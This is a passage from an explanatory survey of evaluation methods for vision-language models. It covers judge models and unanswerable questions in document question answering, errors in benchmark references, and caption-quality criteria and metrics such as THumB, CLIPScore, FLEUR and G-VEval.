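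The judge never receives the document and must treat the reference as correct. Zhang's reason is that a judge with the document may fail to read it, for example when a PDF contains only images or garbled text, and then wrongly report that the answer contains invented information. A judge without the document cannot make this mistake or replace the reference with its own answer. The disadvantage is that it will reject a right answer whenever the reference is wrong.

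Zhang also fixes the judge model and its reasoning settings, and asks researchers to name the judge alongside every score. This addresses a problem Zhang, Su and colleagues found in 2025, when a newer version of GPT-4o raised the scores of the same answers. Fixing the judge does not show that it is accurate, and Zhang reports no comparison with human verdicts. The new scores are higher for the same system and are not comparable with published results on the old version.

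For answers such as a date or an invoice total, a program that compares numbers as numbers is cheaper than a judge and gives the same result every time. A judge is more useful when the answer is a phrase or a list that people can word in many ways, or when the tested system doesn't keep to a format.

### Questions the document does not answer

Benchmarks include unanswerable questions to test whether a model will invent an answer. These questions make up 19.4% of MMLongBench-Doc-V2 and about 6% of DocVQA2026. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (2025) creates them by automatically altering real questions, then uses a VLM to check that the document doesn't answer the altered versions.

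ANLS\* gives 1 for an empty answer to an unanswerable question and 0 for any other answer to one. If the question has an answer, an empty answer and a wrong one both score 0, so guessing doesn't lower the score. The accuracy score in DocVQA2026 works the same way.

MMLongBench-Doc-V2 also reports precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In this invented example, three systems face 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, and each gets 60 of the answerable ones right:

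| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 questions | 60% | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Declines the 20 unanswerable ones | 80% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Also declines 10 that it would have got wrong | 80% | 86% | 75% | 80% |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the last two systems, although most users would prefer the one that makes ten fewer false statements.

The judge accepts only a refusal with nothing added. If a system replies that the report gives no figure for 2024 but that sales in 2023 were $3 million, the judge treats the reply as an answer and marks it wrong. This rule stops systems from hedging, but it also penalizes a reply that many readers would find helpful.

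It isn't always clear whether a question is unanswerable. If someone asks how many cats are on a page with no cats, both "0" and "Not answerable" are defensible. The original benchmark gave the reference 0 to 14 "how many" questions about absent things and the reference "Not answerable" to 56 others, some of them almost identical in form. One brochure had both kinds. No consistent policy could match all of these references.

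Zhang accepts "0" or "none" as well as a refusal if the place named in the question exists and the thing asked about is verifiably absent from it. A question about bicycles in a street photograph with three cars, a truck and no bicycle meets this test. A question about pages 400–640 of a shorter document does not, because the pages don't exist. Neither does a question about a microwave in a dishwasher manual. Zhang applied the rule to all 208 unanswerable questions and widened the accepted answers for 14 of them.

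### Errors in the reference answers

Both a program and a judge depend on the references being right. Zhang changed 106 of the 1,082 entries in MMLongBench-Doc and published the page or the arithmetic behind almost every change:

| Problem | Number | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 26 | The document says something else |
| Defective question | 19 | Wrong page or year, a typo or a false premise |
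| Ambiguous question | 19 | Two readings are defensible and the reference fits only one |
| Incomplete answer | 16 | The reference leaves out items or an equally correct form |
| Should be answerable | 14 | The reference says "Not answerable", but the document has the answer |
| Wrong document | 10 | The PDF is not the one the questions are about |
| Should be unanswerable | 2 | The reference gives an answer that the document does not support |

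Some errors in the reference answers are hard to notice. For instance, an annotator copied a value from the neighbouring row of a table, or counted a cell that runs over two lines as two entries. Amazon's allowance for returns fell from 156 to 62, a change of -60.3%, but the reference answer was 60.3%. Zhang removed one duplicate and the ten questions with the wrong document, leaving 1,071 questions.

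Errors in the reference answers lower the scores of strong systems the most, because a weak system would have got many of the affected questions wrong anyway. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, spread evenly over the benchmark. A system that is right 40% of the time scores about 38%, while one that is right 90% of the time scores about 85.5%. Even a perfect system scores only 95%, and its developers might mistake the missing 5% for a weakness in the model.

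DocVQA2026 seems to have a few errors of this kind too. One validation reference on Hugging Face is "Unkown", so the correct reply "Unknown" has a similarity of only 0.857 and fails. Another is "volitale", apparently for "volatile", and the correct spelling scores 0.75. With only 80 validation questions, these two errors could lower a system's score by 2.5 percentage points. A judge model would probably recognise both as typos.

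Zhang's audit does not establish how common errors are in the whole benchmark. Zhang looked at questions that one system had answered confidently and scored 0 on. This finds errors efficiently, but the questions are not a random sample, and the method misses any question where the system gave the same wrong answer as the reference. The corrections may also favour that system, because nobody checked the other systems' disputed answers in the same way. Zhang did not fully audit the counting and listing questions. In about 95 of them, a capable system's answer differs from the reference, but Zhang could not prove the reference wrong.

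### Checking the place on the page

A model can score full marks with an answer taken from the wrong place, such as an invoice's subtotal when the question asks for the total due and the two amounts are the same. A wrong answer can be a real number from the next row or one that appears nowhere in the document, and ANLS does not distinguish these cases.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues proposed SMuDGE, which combines two scores:

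1. The match score depends on the type of answer. Text gets its Levenshtein similarity. A number gets 1 if it is equal to the reference, allowing for scale (such as thousands against millions), and 0 otherwise. For mixed answers, the program scores the numbers and the words separately and then combines them.
2. The position score uses the coordinates of every word on the page, which OCR software supplies. The program finds the reference and the answer on the page and measures the distance *d* between them, from 0 for the same place to 1 if the answer appears nowhere. The score is e^(−*d*/(1−*d*)), which is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at 0.5 and close to 0 near 1.

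The final score is a weighted average, with position given a weight of 0.75 in most tests. This weight was chosen because it agreed best with how closely models' confidence matched their accuracy on a separate dataset.

For the question "Which age group uses social media the most?", the reference answer is "18-29 year olds". The wrong answer "18-24 year olds" scores 0.93 by Levenshtein similarity and 0 by SMuDGE. The right answer "18-29 group" scores 0.53 by Levenshtein similarity and 0.98 by SMuDGE.

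To test SMuDGE, Nourbakhsh and colleagues collected pairs of answers that SMuDGE and Levenshtein similarity ranked in opposite orders, and asked three researchers which answer deserved the higher score. At least two of the three agreed on 180 pairs from three benchmarks, and on each benchmark most of their choices matched SMuDGE. This is good evidence about cases where the two scores disagree, but it doesn't show how often they do. Switching to SMuDGE made little difference to the overall order of the DocVQA leaderboard, although most of the top ten entries moved by at least one place.

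SMuDGE weights position so heavily that a wrong answer can score high. If a model misreads "up to 12 milligrams" as "up to 1z milligrams", the match score is 0 but the position is perfect, so SMuDGE gives 0.75. That answer would be useless to a user who needs the dose. VISTAQA gives any wrong answer 0 because it takes the geometric mean of correctness and evidence.

These methods also need answers that appear word for word on the page. *BoundingDocs* (Giovannini, Coppini and colleagues, 2025) stores the coordinates of each answer, so researchers can check the value and its location separately. It excludes every question whose answer requires reasoning or summarizing, because such answers have no location. When a value appears several times on a page, the dataset accepts all the positions, so researchers cannot always tell whether a model copied the subtotal or the total. Many DocVQA2026 questions,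 such as how many towns lie along a road, also have no single location to check.

### Qualities these scores leave out

All of these scores measure whether the answer is right, and some also measure whether it comes from the right place, but none measures how clearly it is written. They measure completeness only against the reference. ANLS\* and Zhang's judge both penalize a missing list item, but neither detects when the reference omits something the reader needs. If someone asks when an invoice is due, "30 April" may match the reference even if the next line lists a discount that ends on 10 April.

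They also don't measure unnecessary length. ANLS lowers the score for every extra character, whether or not it helps the reader. The DocVQA2026 program ignores everything before the final tag, and Zhang's judge ignores surrounding prose, so a system that writes 500 words around "30 April" gets the same score as one that writes only the date. People can rate these qualities directly, as they did for document answers in MMHE, a set of human ratings that Oi and colleagues collected.

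## Which qualities besides correctness make a caption or an answer good?

A correct caption or answer can still serve its reader badly, so researchers rate several qualities, called criteria, separately. At least five groups have published lists of criteria for text about images or videos since 2021. The lists overlap a lot, but they often name the same quality differently and sometimes use one name for different qualities.

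### THumB: two scores and three penalties

Researchers had asked people to rate the truthfulness, thoroughness or grammar of captions since the early 2010s, but the ratings depended heavily on how each person understood the scale. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) set out detailed scoring rules, called THumB. Four of the researchers used them to score 2,500 captions of 500 COCO photographs. Each photograph had one caption from a person and one from each of four models of the time.

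Each caption gets two main scores from 1 to 5. Precision measures how accurate the caption is, and recall measures how much of the important information in the image it covers. The rater averages the two and subtracts any penalties:

total = (precision + recall) / 2 − penalties

One photograph shows an otter on the sand next to two frisbees. The caption "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground" gets 3 for precision, because the animal and the number of frisbees are wrong, and 4 for recall, for a total score of 3.5. Raters judge recall by asking what image a reader would imagine from the caption. Recall is low if many very different images would fit.

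An error counts only once. The rater corrects it mentally before scoring recall, so the dog caption does not also lose marks for failing to mention an otter. Without this rule, vague captions would do too well. "There is something on something" is accurate and gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall, for an overall score of 3. "A dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" gets 3 and 5, for an overall score of 4.

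Kasai and colleagues at first also rated fluency from 1 to 5, but most captions were highly fluent, and a whole point was too much to take off for a small slip. They instead deducted 0.1 for a mistake that a grammar checker could easily fix, such as "a otter", 0.5 for a duplication ("donuts and doughnuts"), an ambiguity or a misleading misspelling, and 0.5 or more for a broken sentence. The average deduction across all captions was 0.01.

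The conciseness penalty takes 0.5 off captions that describe every detail in the picture. Without it, a model could raise its recall this way and keep its precision, as long as the details were true. Raters applied it only twice, both times to captions written by people, because the models of 2021 wrote short ones. The third penalty, for non-inclusive language about people, is 0.5 for a comment on someone's looks, such as "very pretty girl", and 2 for worse cases.

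| Source of captions | Precision | Recall | Fluency penalty | Total | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.005 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 0.004 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.014 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

Human-written captions ranked first, with their largest lead in recall, although they also had the most language errors. CIDEr ranked them below three of the four models. For example, one photograph shows a burst fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow. Two models' captions, which differ by one word, said that a red hydrant was "spewing" or "spraying" water on a street. Both got 5 for precision and 3 for recall, but their CIDEr scores were 139.2 and 205.2. The human caption mentioned the rainbow and got 5 for both precision and recall,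 but it had the lowest CIDEr score of the three, 120.5.

The human captions' lead is probably somewhat too large. For 13% of the photographs, the original human caption would have scored below 4, so the researchers replaced it with another human caption to represent a person making a reasonable effort. They did not replace weak machine captions. The replacements would explain the whole 0.31 lead over VinVL-large only if the discarded captions scored about 2.4 points lower than the new ones, which is unlikely on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was high (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall), but the second rater checked the first rater's scores instead of scoring afresh, which tends to raise agreement.

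Kasai and colleagues also compared automatic metrics with their human scores, caption by caption. CIDEr's correlation was 0.21 with precision and 0.11 with recall. CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image, correlated more with recall (0.28) than with precision (0.17). No metric's correlation with fluency reached 0.1, but fluency penalties were so rare that the fluency scores barely varied.

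### Five lists compared

Oi and colleagues use five criteria in HarmonicEval, their VLM-based scoring method, and in the MMHE ratings:

- Correctness is how accurately the text reflects the image and the input text.
- Completeness is how far it covers all the relevant and significant details.
- Clarity is how easily a reader can understand it.
- Fluency is grammatical accuracy and natural flow.
- Conciseness is conveying the information without unnecessary words.

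*EXPERT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains the scores of image captions in terms of fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. *G-VEval* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2025) rates captions of short videos for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and relevance, but gives captions of still images a single overall score. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) has raters consider accuracy, helpfulness and linguistic quality in replies in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu.

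| Question about the text | THumB | HarmonicEval | EXPERT | G-VEval | VLURes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the image? | Precision | Correctness | Relevance | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Does it cover what matters? | Recall | Completeness | Descriptiveness | Completeness | – |
| Does it stay on the subject? | – | – | Relevance | Relevance | – |
| Is it grammatical and natural? | Fluency (penalty) | Fluency | Fluency | – | Linguistic quality |
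| Is it easy to understand? | Fluency (penalty for ambiguity) | Clarity | – | Conciseness | – |
| Is it free of needless words and details? | Conciseness (penalty) | Conciseness | – | Conciseness | – |
| Does it describe people respectfully? | Inclusive language (penalty) | – | – | – | – |
| Is it useful? | – | – | – | – | Helpfulness |

"Relevance" is the name most likely to mislead, because EXPERT and G-VEval use it differently. For a photograph of one dog chasing a frisbee, EXPERT's explanation of the caption "Three dogs are running in a field" lists the wrong number of dogs under relevance and the missing frisbee under descriptiveness. In G-VEval, the wrong number would fall under accuracy, and relevance covers text that doesn't belong in a caption at all, such as a closing question to the user.

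VLURes uses three criteria but reports a single score from 1 to 100, so a reader can't tell which quality caused a difference between scores. In one test, GPT-4o's captions averaged 85.1 in English and 78.5 in Urdu. The Urdu captions may contain more mistakes about the image, or they may only be more clumsily written.

Separate scores can be hard to assign consistently. Oi and colleagues report that even experts found this harder as the number of criteria grew. When they tried crowdsourcing, they had trouble getting ratings that followed the scales, because raters needed the process explained to them directly.

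### One image, four captions

In this invented example, a photograph shows a girl in a yellow raincoat holding a red umbrella over a dog at a bus stop. The ratings, from 1 to 5, are also invented.

| Caption | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Fluency | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A girl in a yellow raincoat holds a red umbrella over a cat at a bus stop. | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
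| B. A girl is outside. | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| C. Girl in yellow raincoat she hold red umbrella over dog at bus stop. | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| D. A girl who is wearing a raincoat that is yellow in colour is holding an umbrella, which is red, and she is holding the umbrella over a dog, and the girl and the dog are both at a bus stop. | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |

The plain average puts caption A first, although it is the only one that contains a false statement. If THumB deducted 0.5 each for C's broken sentence and D's padding, C and D would get 4.5, A would get 4 and B would get 3. The two methods use almost the same information but put different captions first, because THumB makes only a small deduction for style while the plain average gives it three fifths of the weight. THumB's order seems more sensible for most uses, since a reader can recover the facts from C and D but not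 from A or B.

Faults in one criterion can also affect related ones, even in an example designed to keep the criteria separate. Caption C's grammar makes it slightly harder to understand, and caption D is grammatical but does not flow naturally.

### Clarity against fluency

A text can be fluent but unclear. Kasai and colleagues give the example "A cat is on a table with a cloth on it", which is good English but leaves open whether the cloth is on the cat or the table. Caption C above has bad grammar but a clear meaning. THumB has no clarity criterion, so the cat caption loses points under fluency.

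Researchers who evaluate other kinds of generated text have the same difficulty. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, read about 300 papers and found that many define the same criterion differently or so vaguely that raters can't be sure what it means. They tested one detailed definition of fluency that requires sentences to be grammatical, "non-repetitive" and "with clear meanings". In HarmonicEval, that definition would cover fluency, clarity and part of conciseness.

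Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Its ratings for the different criteria mostly correlated with each other much more strongly than human ratings did. In some cases, its ratings for one criterion agreed better with human ratings for another criterion than with human ratings for the same one. Its written explanations showed why, because they included comments on qualities it had not been asked to judge. GPT-4 had similar problems. Both models are now old and the summaries involved no images, so this is weak evidence about current judges. It is still a good reason to check whether a judge's clarity and fluency scores ever differ.

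A list of errors to count probably helps raters more than a longer general definition. THumB provides such a list for fluency. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) defines fluent text for raters as grammatical English without obvious mistakes that a person would not typically make, and treats simple English as equal to complex English. It defines coherence separately, as keeping to a consistent thread. For clarity, raters might similarly check whether the reader can tell which object each phrase refers to.

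### Completeness against conciseness

Conciseness and completeness conflict only when every phrase of a long text adds something. Caption D is wordy, and an editor could cut it by more than half without losing a fact. Kasai and colleagues, however, penalize a caption of a woman on a beach that also mentions her bent knees, her towel, the stripes on her umbrella, the sand around her and the clear sky. They call it overly repetitive, but nearly every phrase adds information, so cutting one would make the caption less complete unless the detail didn't matter.

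Under G-VEval's definition of conciseness, raters look for both unnecessary details and repetition. Scoring the two separately would be more useful, because raters can spot repetition from the text alone but need some idea of what the reader wants before they can call a detail unnecessary.

The question partly determines which details belong in an answer. Oi and colleagues expected conciseness to matter most for questions about photographs and documents, and completeness to matter more for captions. The question alone may not be enough to decide, because the choice also depends on who will use the answer. For example, an early-payment discount is useful to the person paying the invoice but unnecessary for a program that files due dates.

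A caption doesn't answer a question, so raters rely on their own sense of what is important. For a photograph of a holiday meal, Kasai and colleagues gave a recall score of 3 to "A table with a turkey and other food on it" and 5 to a caption that identified a traditional Thanksgiving dinner. They note that this judgment is specific to North America. They also suggest adjusting the weights to suit the use, such as counting recall more heavily for social media, where captions need to be engaging.

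Automatic metrics can also penalize missing detail more than people do. Kim and colleagues examined the 100 captions on which EXPERT's score differed most from the human score. The most common error was too low a score for a caption that lacked detail. Training a model to maximize such a metric would probably produce longer captions than people want.

Length rules cannot replace this judgment. COCO's caption writers had to describe the important parts of the scene, leave out the unimportant ones and use at least eight words. Kasai and colleagues found many subjective additions such as "very nice" in the captions and suspect that workers used them to reach the minimum. VLURes instead tells raters to ignore length, which stops them from rewarding long replies for their length but also from penalizing padding.

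### Does fluency still need measuring?

Fluency no longer distinguishes ordinary VLMs that write in English, though some newer models do write badly. THumB's fluency penalties were already close to zero in 2021, and most fluency ratings in MMHE are fives. Oi and colleagues kept the criterion because without it a correct but badly written text could get a high score.

Most VLMs write one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion VLM starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over a fixed number of steps, in an order based on its confidence. This can be faster because the model can fill several blanks at once. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, September 2026) compared six diffusion models with four that write left to right. Each model described 500 COCO photographs in at most 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then read each caption without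 the image and marked which of five kinds of error it obviously contained. The table gives the percentage of captions with each kind.

| Model | Grammar | Repetition | Incoherence | Cut off | Unnatural phrasing | Any error except cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left to right** | | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
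| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Diffusion, 128 steps** | | | | | | |
| Dream-VL | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| LLaDA-V | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| LaViDa-Dream | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
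| Dimple | 3.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| **Diffusion, 64 steps** | | | | | | |
| Dream-VL | 21.2 | 21.6 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 29.4 | 43.8 |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | 60.0 | 64.6 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 82.0 | 87.6 |

With 500 captions per model, 0.2% is a single caption, so the small differences mean little. Two diffusion models wrote as cleanly as the left-to-right models, but three others made errors in 8% to 14% of their captions. Halving the number of steps, which a developer might do to save time, ruined most of LaViDa-LLaDA's captions and nearly half of Dream-VL's.

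Atabuzzaman and Thomas also made two of the models write from left to right without retraining them. Dimple's error rate fell from 13.8% to 2.0% and LaViDa-LLaDA's from 3.0% to 1.2%. Since nothing else about the models had changed, the order and speed of filling in the blanks must cause most of these errors.

The number of steps hardly affected LaViDa-LLaDA's correctness. With 128 steps, 18.4% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 18.9% with 64 steps. A metric that counts only invented objects would have given the two settings similar scores, even though one of them produced mostly faulty English. A fluency check is worth the small extra effort for developers who change how a model generates text.

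Atabuzzaman and Thomas did not compare GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human ones, and it seems to have confused some of the categories. The prompt defines unnatural phrasing as awkward but grammatically correct text, so the same text should not be marked as both unnatural and ungrammatical. Yet at 64 steps, GPT-4o-mini found grammatical errors in 60% of LaViDa-LLaDA's captions and unnatural phrasing in 82%, so at least 42% had both marks. A long caption can contain one sentence of each kind, but this much overlap suggests that the judge often marked the same fault twice. The last column of the table is therefore safer to rely on than the separate categories.

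Researchers also disagree about whether an unfinished sentence is a language error. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* tells raters to ignore one. Kim and colleagues' metric treats it as a fluency problem in the caption "A baby laying on a bed with a blue", which people rated only 0.20 out of 1. Atabuzzaman and Thomas report their totals with and without unfinished sentences. In their study, the left-to-right models mostly hit the 128-token limit, so the cut-off captions are better evidence about length than about grammar. Those models averaged 84 to 99 words per caption when prompted with "Describe the image", and many captions would have been longer without the limit. Kasai and colleagues predicted in 2021 that the conciseness penalty might become more important as models learned to recognise more objects.

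## How can a caption be scored without a reference caption?

References are expensive to collect, and even five captions of a photograph leave out true things that a sixth person might mention. A reference-free metric avoids both problems by comparing the caption with the image. CLIPScore, which made this approach popular in 2021, measures how well the two match. Later methods ask a VLM for a rating. Since 2025, researchers have also trained much smaller models to predict human ratings with far less compute.

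### How CLIPScore works

CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, in this case a list of 512 numbers. Training pushed the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart. Hessel and colleagues used the finished model without further training:

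1. The image network computes an embedding **v** for the image.
2. The text network computes an embedding **c** for the caption. The researchers put "A photo depicts" in front of each caption because it improved the results slightly.
3. A program computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
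4. The score is 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0).

In practice the cosines ranged only from about 0 to 0.4, so they are multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores over most of the range from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the order of the captions, so it doesn't affect rank correlations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that embeddings have three numbers instead of 512, and that a photograph of a dog has the embedding (1, 2, 2). The caption "A dog catches a frisbee" has the embedding (3, 0, 0), and "A plate of pasta" has (1, −2, 2). All three embeddings have length 3. The products for the first caption add up to 3, so the cosine is 3/9 = 0.33 and the score is 0.83. The products for the second add up to 1 − 4 + 4 = 1, so the cosine is 1/9 = 0.11 and the score is 0.28.

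If references are available, a variant called RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore and the candidate's cosine similarity to the closest reference.

### The usual test sets

Most papers on caption metrics use the same few sets:

| Set | Contents | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | 5,664 image-caption pairs | Three experts rate each caption from 1 to 4 |
| Flickr8k-CF | 47,830 image-caption pairs | At least three crowd workers say whether the caption fits, and the share of "yes" votes is the score |
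| Composite | 3,995 images with three candidate captions each | A rating from 1 to 5 |
| Pascal-50S | 4,000 pairs of captions | 48 judgments per pair of which caption is closer to a reference |
| FOIL | COCO captions and copies with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle" | None, since the original caption counts as correct |

For the first three sets, researchers report Kendall's tau times 100. For the other two, they report pairwise accuracy.

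Without any references, CLIPScore correlated better with human judgments on Flickr8k-Expert (Kendall's tau of 51.2) than CIDEr (43.9) and SPICE (44.9) did with four or five references per image. The gap was larger on Composite, where CLIPScore reached 53.8, CIDEr 37.7 and SPICE 40.3. On FOIL, which tests whether a metric scores a correct caption above one with a wrong noun, CLIPScore's accuracy was 87.2%. CIDEr's was 82.5% with one reference and 90.6% with four.

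CLIP might have done well because the test photographs were among the web images in its training data. To check this, Hessel and colleagues collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online and captioned them with two systems. In 86% of cases, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that at least two of three researchers preferred. Always choosing the shorter caption would have matched the researchers' preference in 72% of cases.

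CLIPScore did badly when a good caption contained facts that the photograph doesn't show. On captions for *New York Times* photographs, its scores matched people's preferences for 65% of caption pairs, against 93% for METEOR. For a photograph of a room, it gave a higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", but people preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, which had organised a tour of the home. CLIPScore also tends to give literal captions higher scores. People found captions written in the voice of a given personality more engaging than plain ones in 65% of comparisons, but CLIPScore scored the plain one higher in 80%.

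### What an image-text match leaves out

CLIP was trained to tell an image's own caption apart from captions of other images. Most of the other captions described unrelated things, so nouns and adjectives were usually enough to identify the right one. Training therefore did little to make the text network encode who did what to whom, or whether the caption was grammatical.

Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore*, tested CLIPScore on Winoground, a benchmark in which each example has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order. A metric solves an example only if it matches each caption to the right image and each image to the right caption. CLIPScore solved 8.5% of the examples, fewer than the 16.7% expected from random guessing. People solved 85.5%.

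CLIPScore also ignores the end of long captions, because CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens, or roughly 50 to 60 words. Gomes and colleagues built a benchmark of long captions in which GPT-4o had inserted errors after that point. CLIPScore could not distinguish the correct captions from the faulty ones, because the text it used was the same in both. For shorter captions, it has no separate penalty for unnecessary words.

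*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation* (2023) introduced PAC-S, a close relative of CLIPScore. PAC-S uses a version of CLIP with extra training on machine-generated images and captions, and multiplies the cosine by 2 instead of CLIPScore's 2.5. UMIC uses a different image-text model with extra training on deliberately wrong captions.

*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) tested three reference-free metrics, including CLIPScore and PAC-S, on pairs of captions that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The metrics had difficulty telling such captions apart, although their scores correlate well with human judgments. All three handled negation poorly, and CLIPScore and PAC-S scores hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the words. All three scores also depended on the size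 of the objects mentioned, and CLIPScore and PAC-S scores depended on the number of mentions too.

Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*, audited CLIPScore and PAC-S on COCO photographs for eight factors, including object size, spatial relations and cultural context. Captions that referred to African cultures scored 5.5% lower with CLIPScore and 4.8% lower with PAC-S, and those that referred to Arabian cultures scored 4.9% and 5.3% lower. Both metrics favoured scenes with large objects or animals by 20% to 30%. Neither score changed much with word order or when a spatial relation was negated, such as "not on the table" instead of "on the table". CLIPScore tended to change with sentence complexity, while PAC-S was less sensitive to wordiness and names.

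The cultural penalty matters most when a developer uses the metric to choose between captions of the same image, because a model that correctly names the culture could score lower than one that leaves it out. Part of a 5% drop could also come from adding any extra word, so *Do Image–Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes neutral adjectives and controls of the same length in its audit of five metrics. Bias against large or small objects matters less when every model captions the same photographs, although it can still favour a model that mentions only the largest object in each.

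### FLEUR: a rating from a VLM

*FLEUR* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2024) gets the score directly from a VLM, LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The prompt contains the image, the caption and an instruction to rate the caption from 0.0 to 1.0 and print only the number. It defines 0.0 as meaning that the caption does not describe the image at all, and 1.0 as meaning that it "accurately and clearly describes the image".

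VLMs give the same few scores to many captions. InstructBLIP, another model the researchers tried, gave a score of 0.5 to about 99% of the captions in Flickr8k-Expert. Such scores cannot rank captions because nearly all of them are tied.

Lee and colleagues solved this with score smoothing. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Instead of using only the digit that the model wrote, they average over all ten possible digits, weighted by these probabilities. In their worked example, LLaVA wrote "0.85". These were its probabilities for the first decimal place:

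| Digit | 0–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.212 | 0.384 | 0.276 |

The weighted average for the first decimal place is 7.71. For the second, the model gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.35 and spread the rest fairly evenly, so the average is 3.47. The smoothed score is 0.1 × 7.71 + 0.01 × 3.47, or about 0.81. Another caption might also get "0.85" but with more of the probability on 7 and less on 9, so its smoothed score would be lower, which breaks the tie.

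The result only approximates the expected rating, because the probabilities for the second digit apply only to numbers that begin with 0.8. The error is small, since the second digit can contribute at most 0.09. A separate rule covers the output "1.0", where the digit before the decimal point matters.

Smoothing raised FLEUR's tau on Flickr8k-Expert from 34.9 to 53.0 and its accuracy on Pascal-50S from 65.1% to 83.2%, but lowered its tau on Flickr8k-CF from 51.6 to 38.6. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for two other VLM-based scorers, so the drop probably comes from the statistic used on Flickr8k-CF, tau-b, which favours coarse scores when the human ratings are also coarse.

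Tau-b penalizes a metric for giving different scores to captions that people rated the same. Suppose people reject two captions and accept two others. A metric that scores them 0, 0, 1 and 1 gets a tau-b of 1. A metric that scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 gets only 0.82, although it also ranks both accepted captions above both rejected ones. Many captions in Flickr8k-CF have tied ratings, because three votes allow only four different ratings. Tau-b values for smoothed and unsmoothed scores are therefore not comparable on that set.

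FLEUR can also explain its score if the user follows the rating with "Why? Tell me the reason." The explanation partly depends on the score already in the conversation. For example, the caption for a photograph of a couple on a beach wrongly describes the woman as wearing a blue headscarf and a blue sweater. Given the unsmoothed score of 0.75, LLaVA wrote that the caption was right about her clothes. Given the smoothed score of 0.59, it wrote that she was wearing a black jacket and a pink belt.

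### G-VEval: reasons before the score

Tong and colleagues reversed this order in G-VEval, which has GPT-4o write a detailed reason before the score. The steps in the prompt are to look at the image, read any references, compare the caption with them, check how well it covers the main points and how much of it is irrelevant or redundant, and then choose a whole number from 0 to 100. G-VEval then averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as FLEUR does with digits.

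Tong and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on Flickr8k-Expert. They tested in a mode that uses references but no image, so the results may differ for the image-only mode.

| Version | Tau-b | Tau-c |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.4 | 58.6 |
| Without averaging over probabilities | 59.1 | 54.8 |
| Without the list of steps | 50.2 | 48.4 |
| Without a written reason | 52.4 | 26.9 |

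When GPT-4o didn't have to write a reason before scoring a caption, tau-c fell by more than half, but tau-b fell much less. Tau-c doesn't correct for ties the way tau-b does, so GPT-4o was probably giving many captions the same score. Writing a reason first seems to help partly by spreading out the scores.

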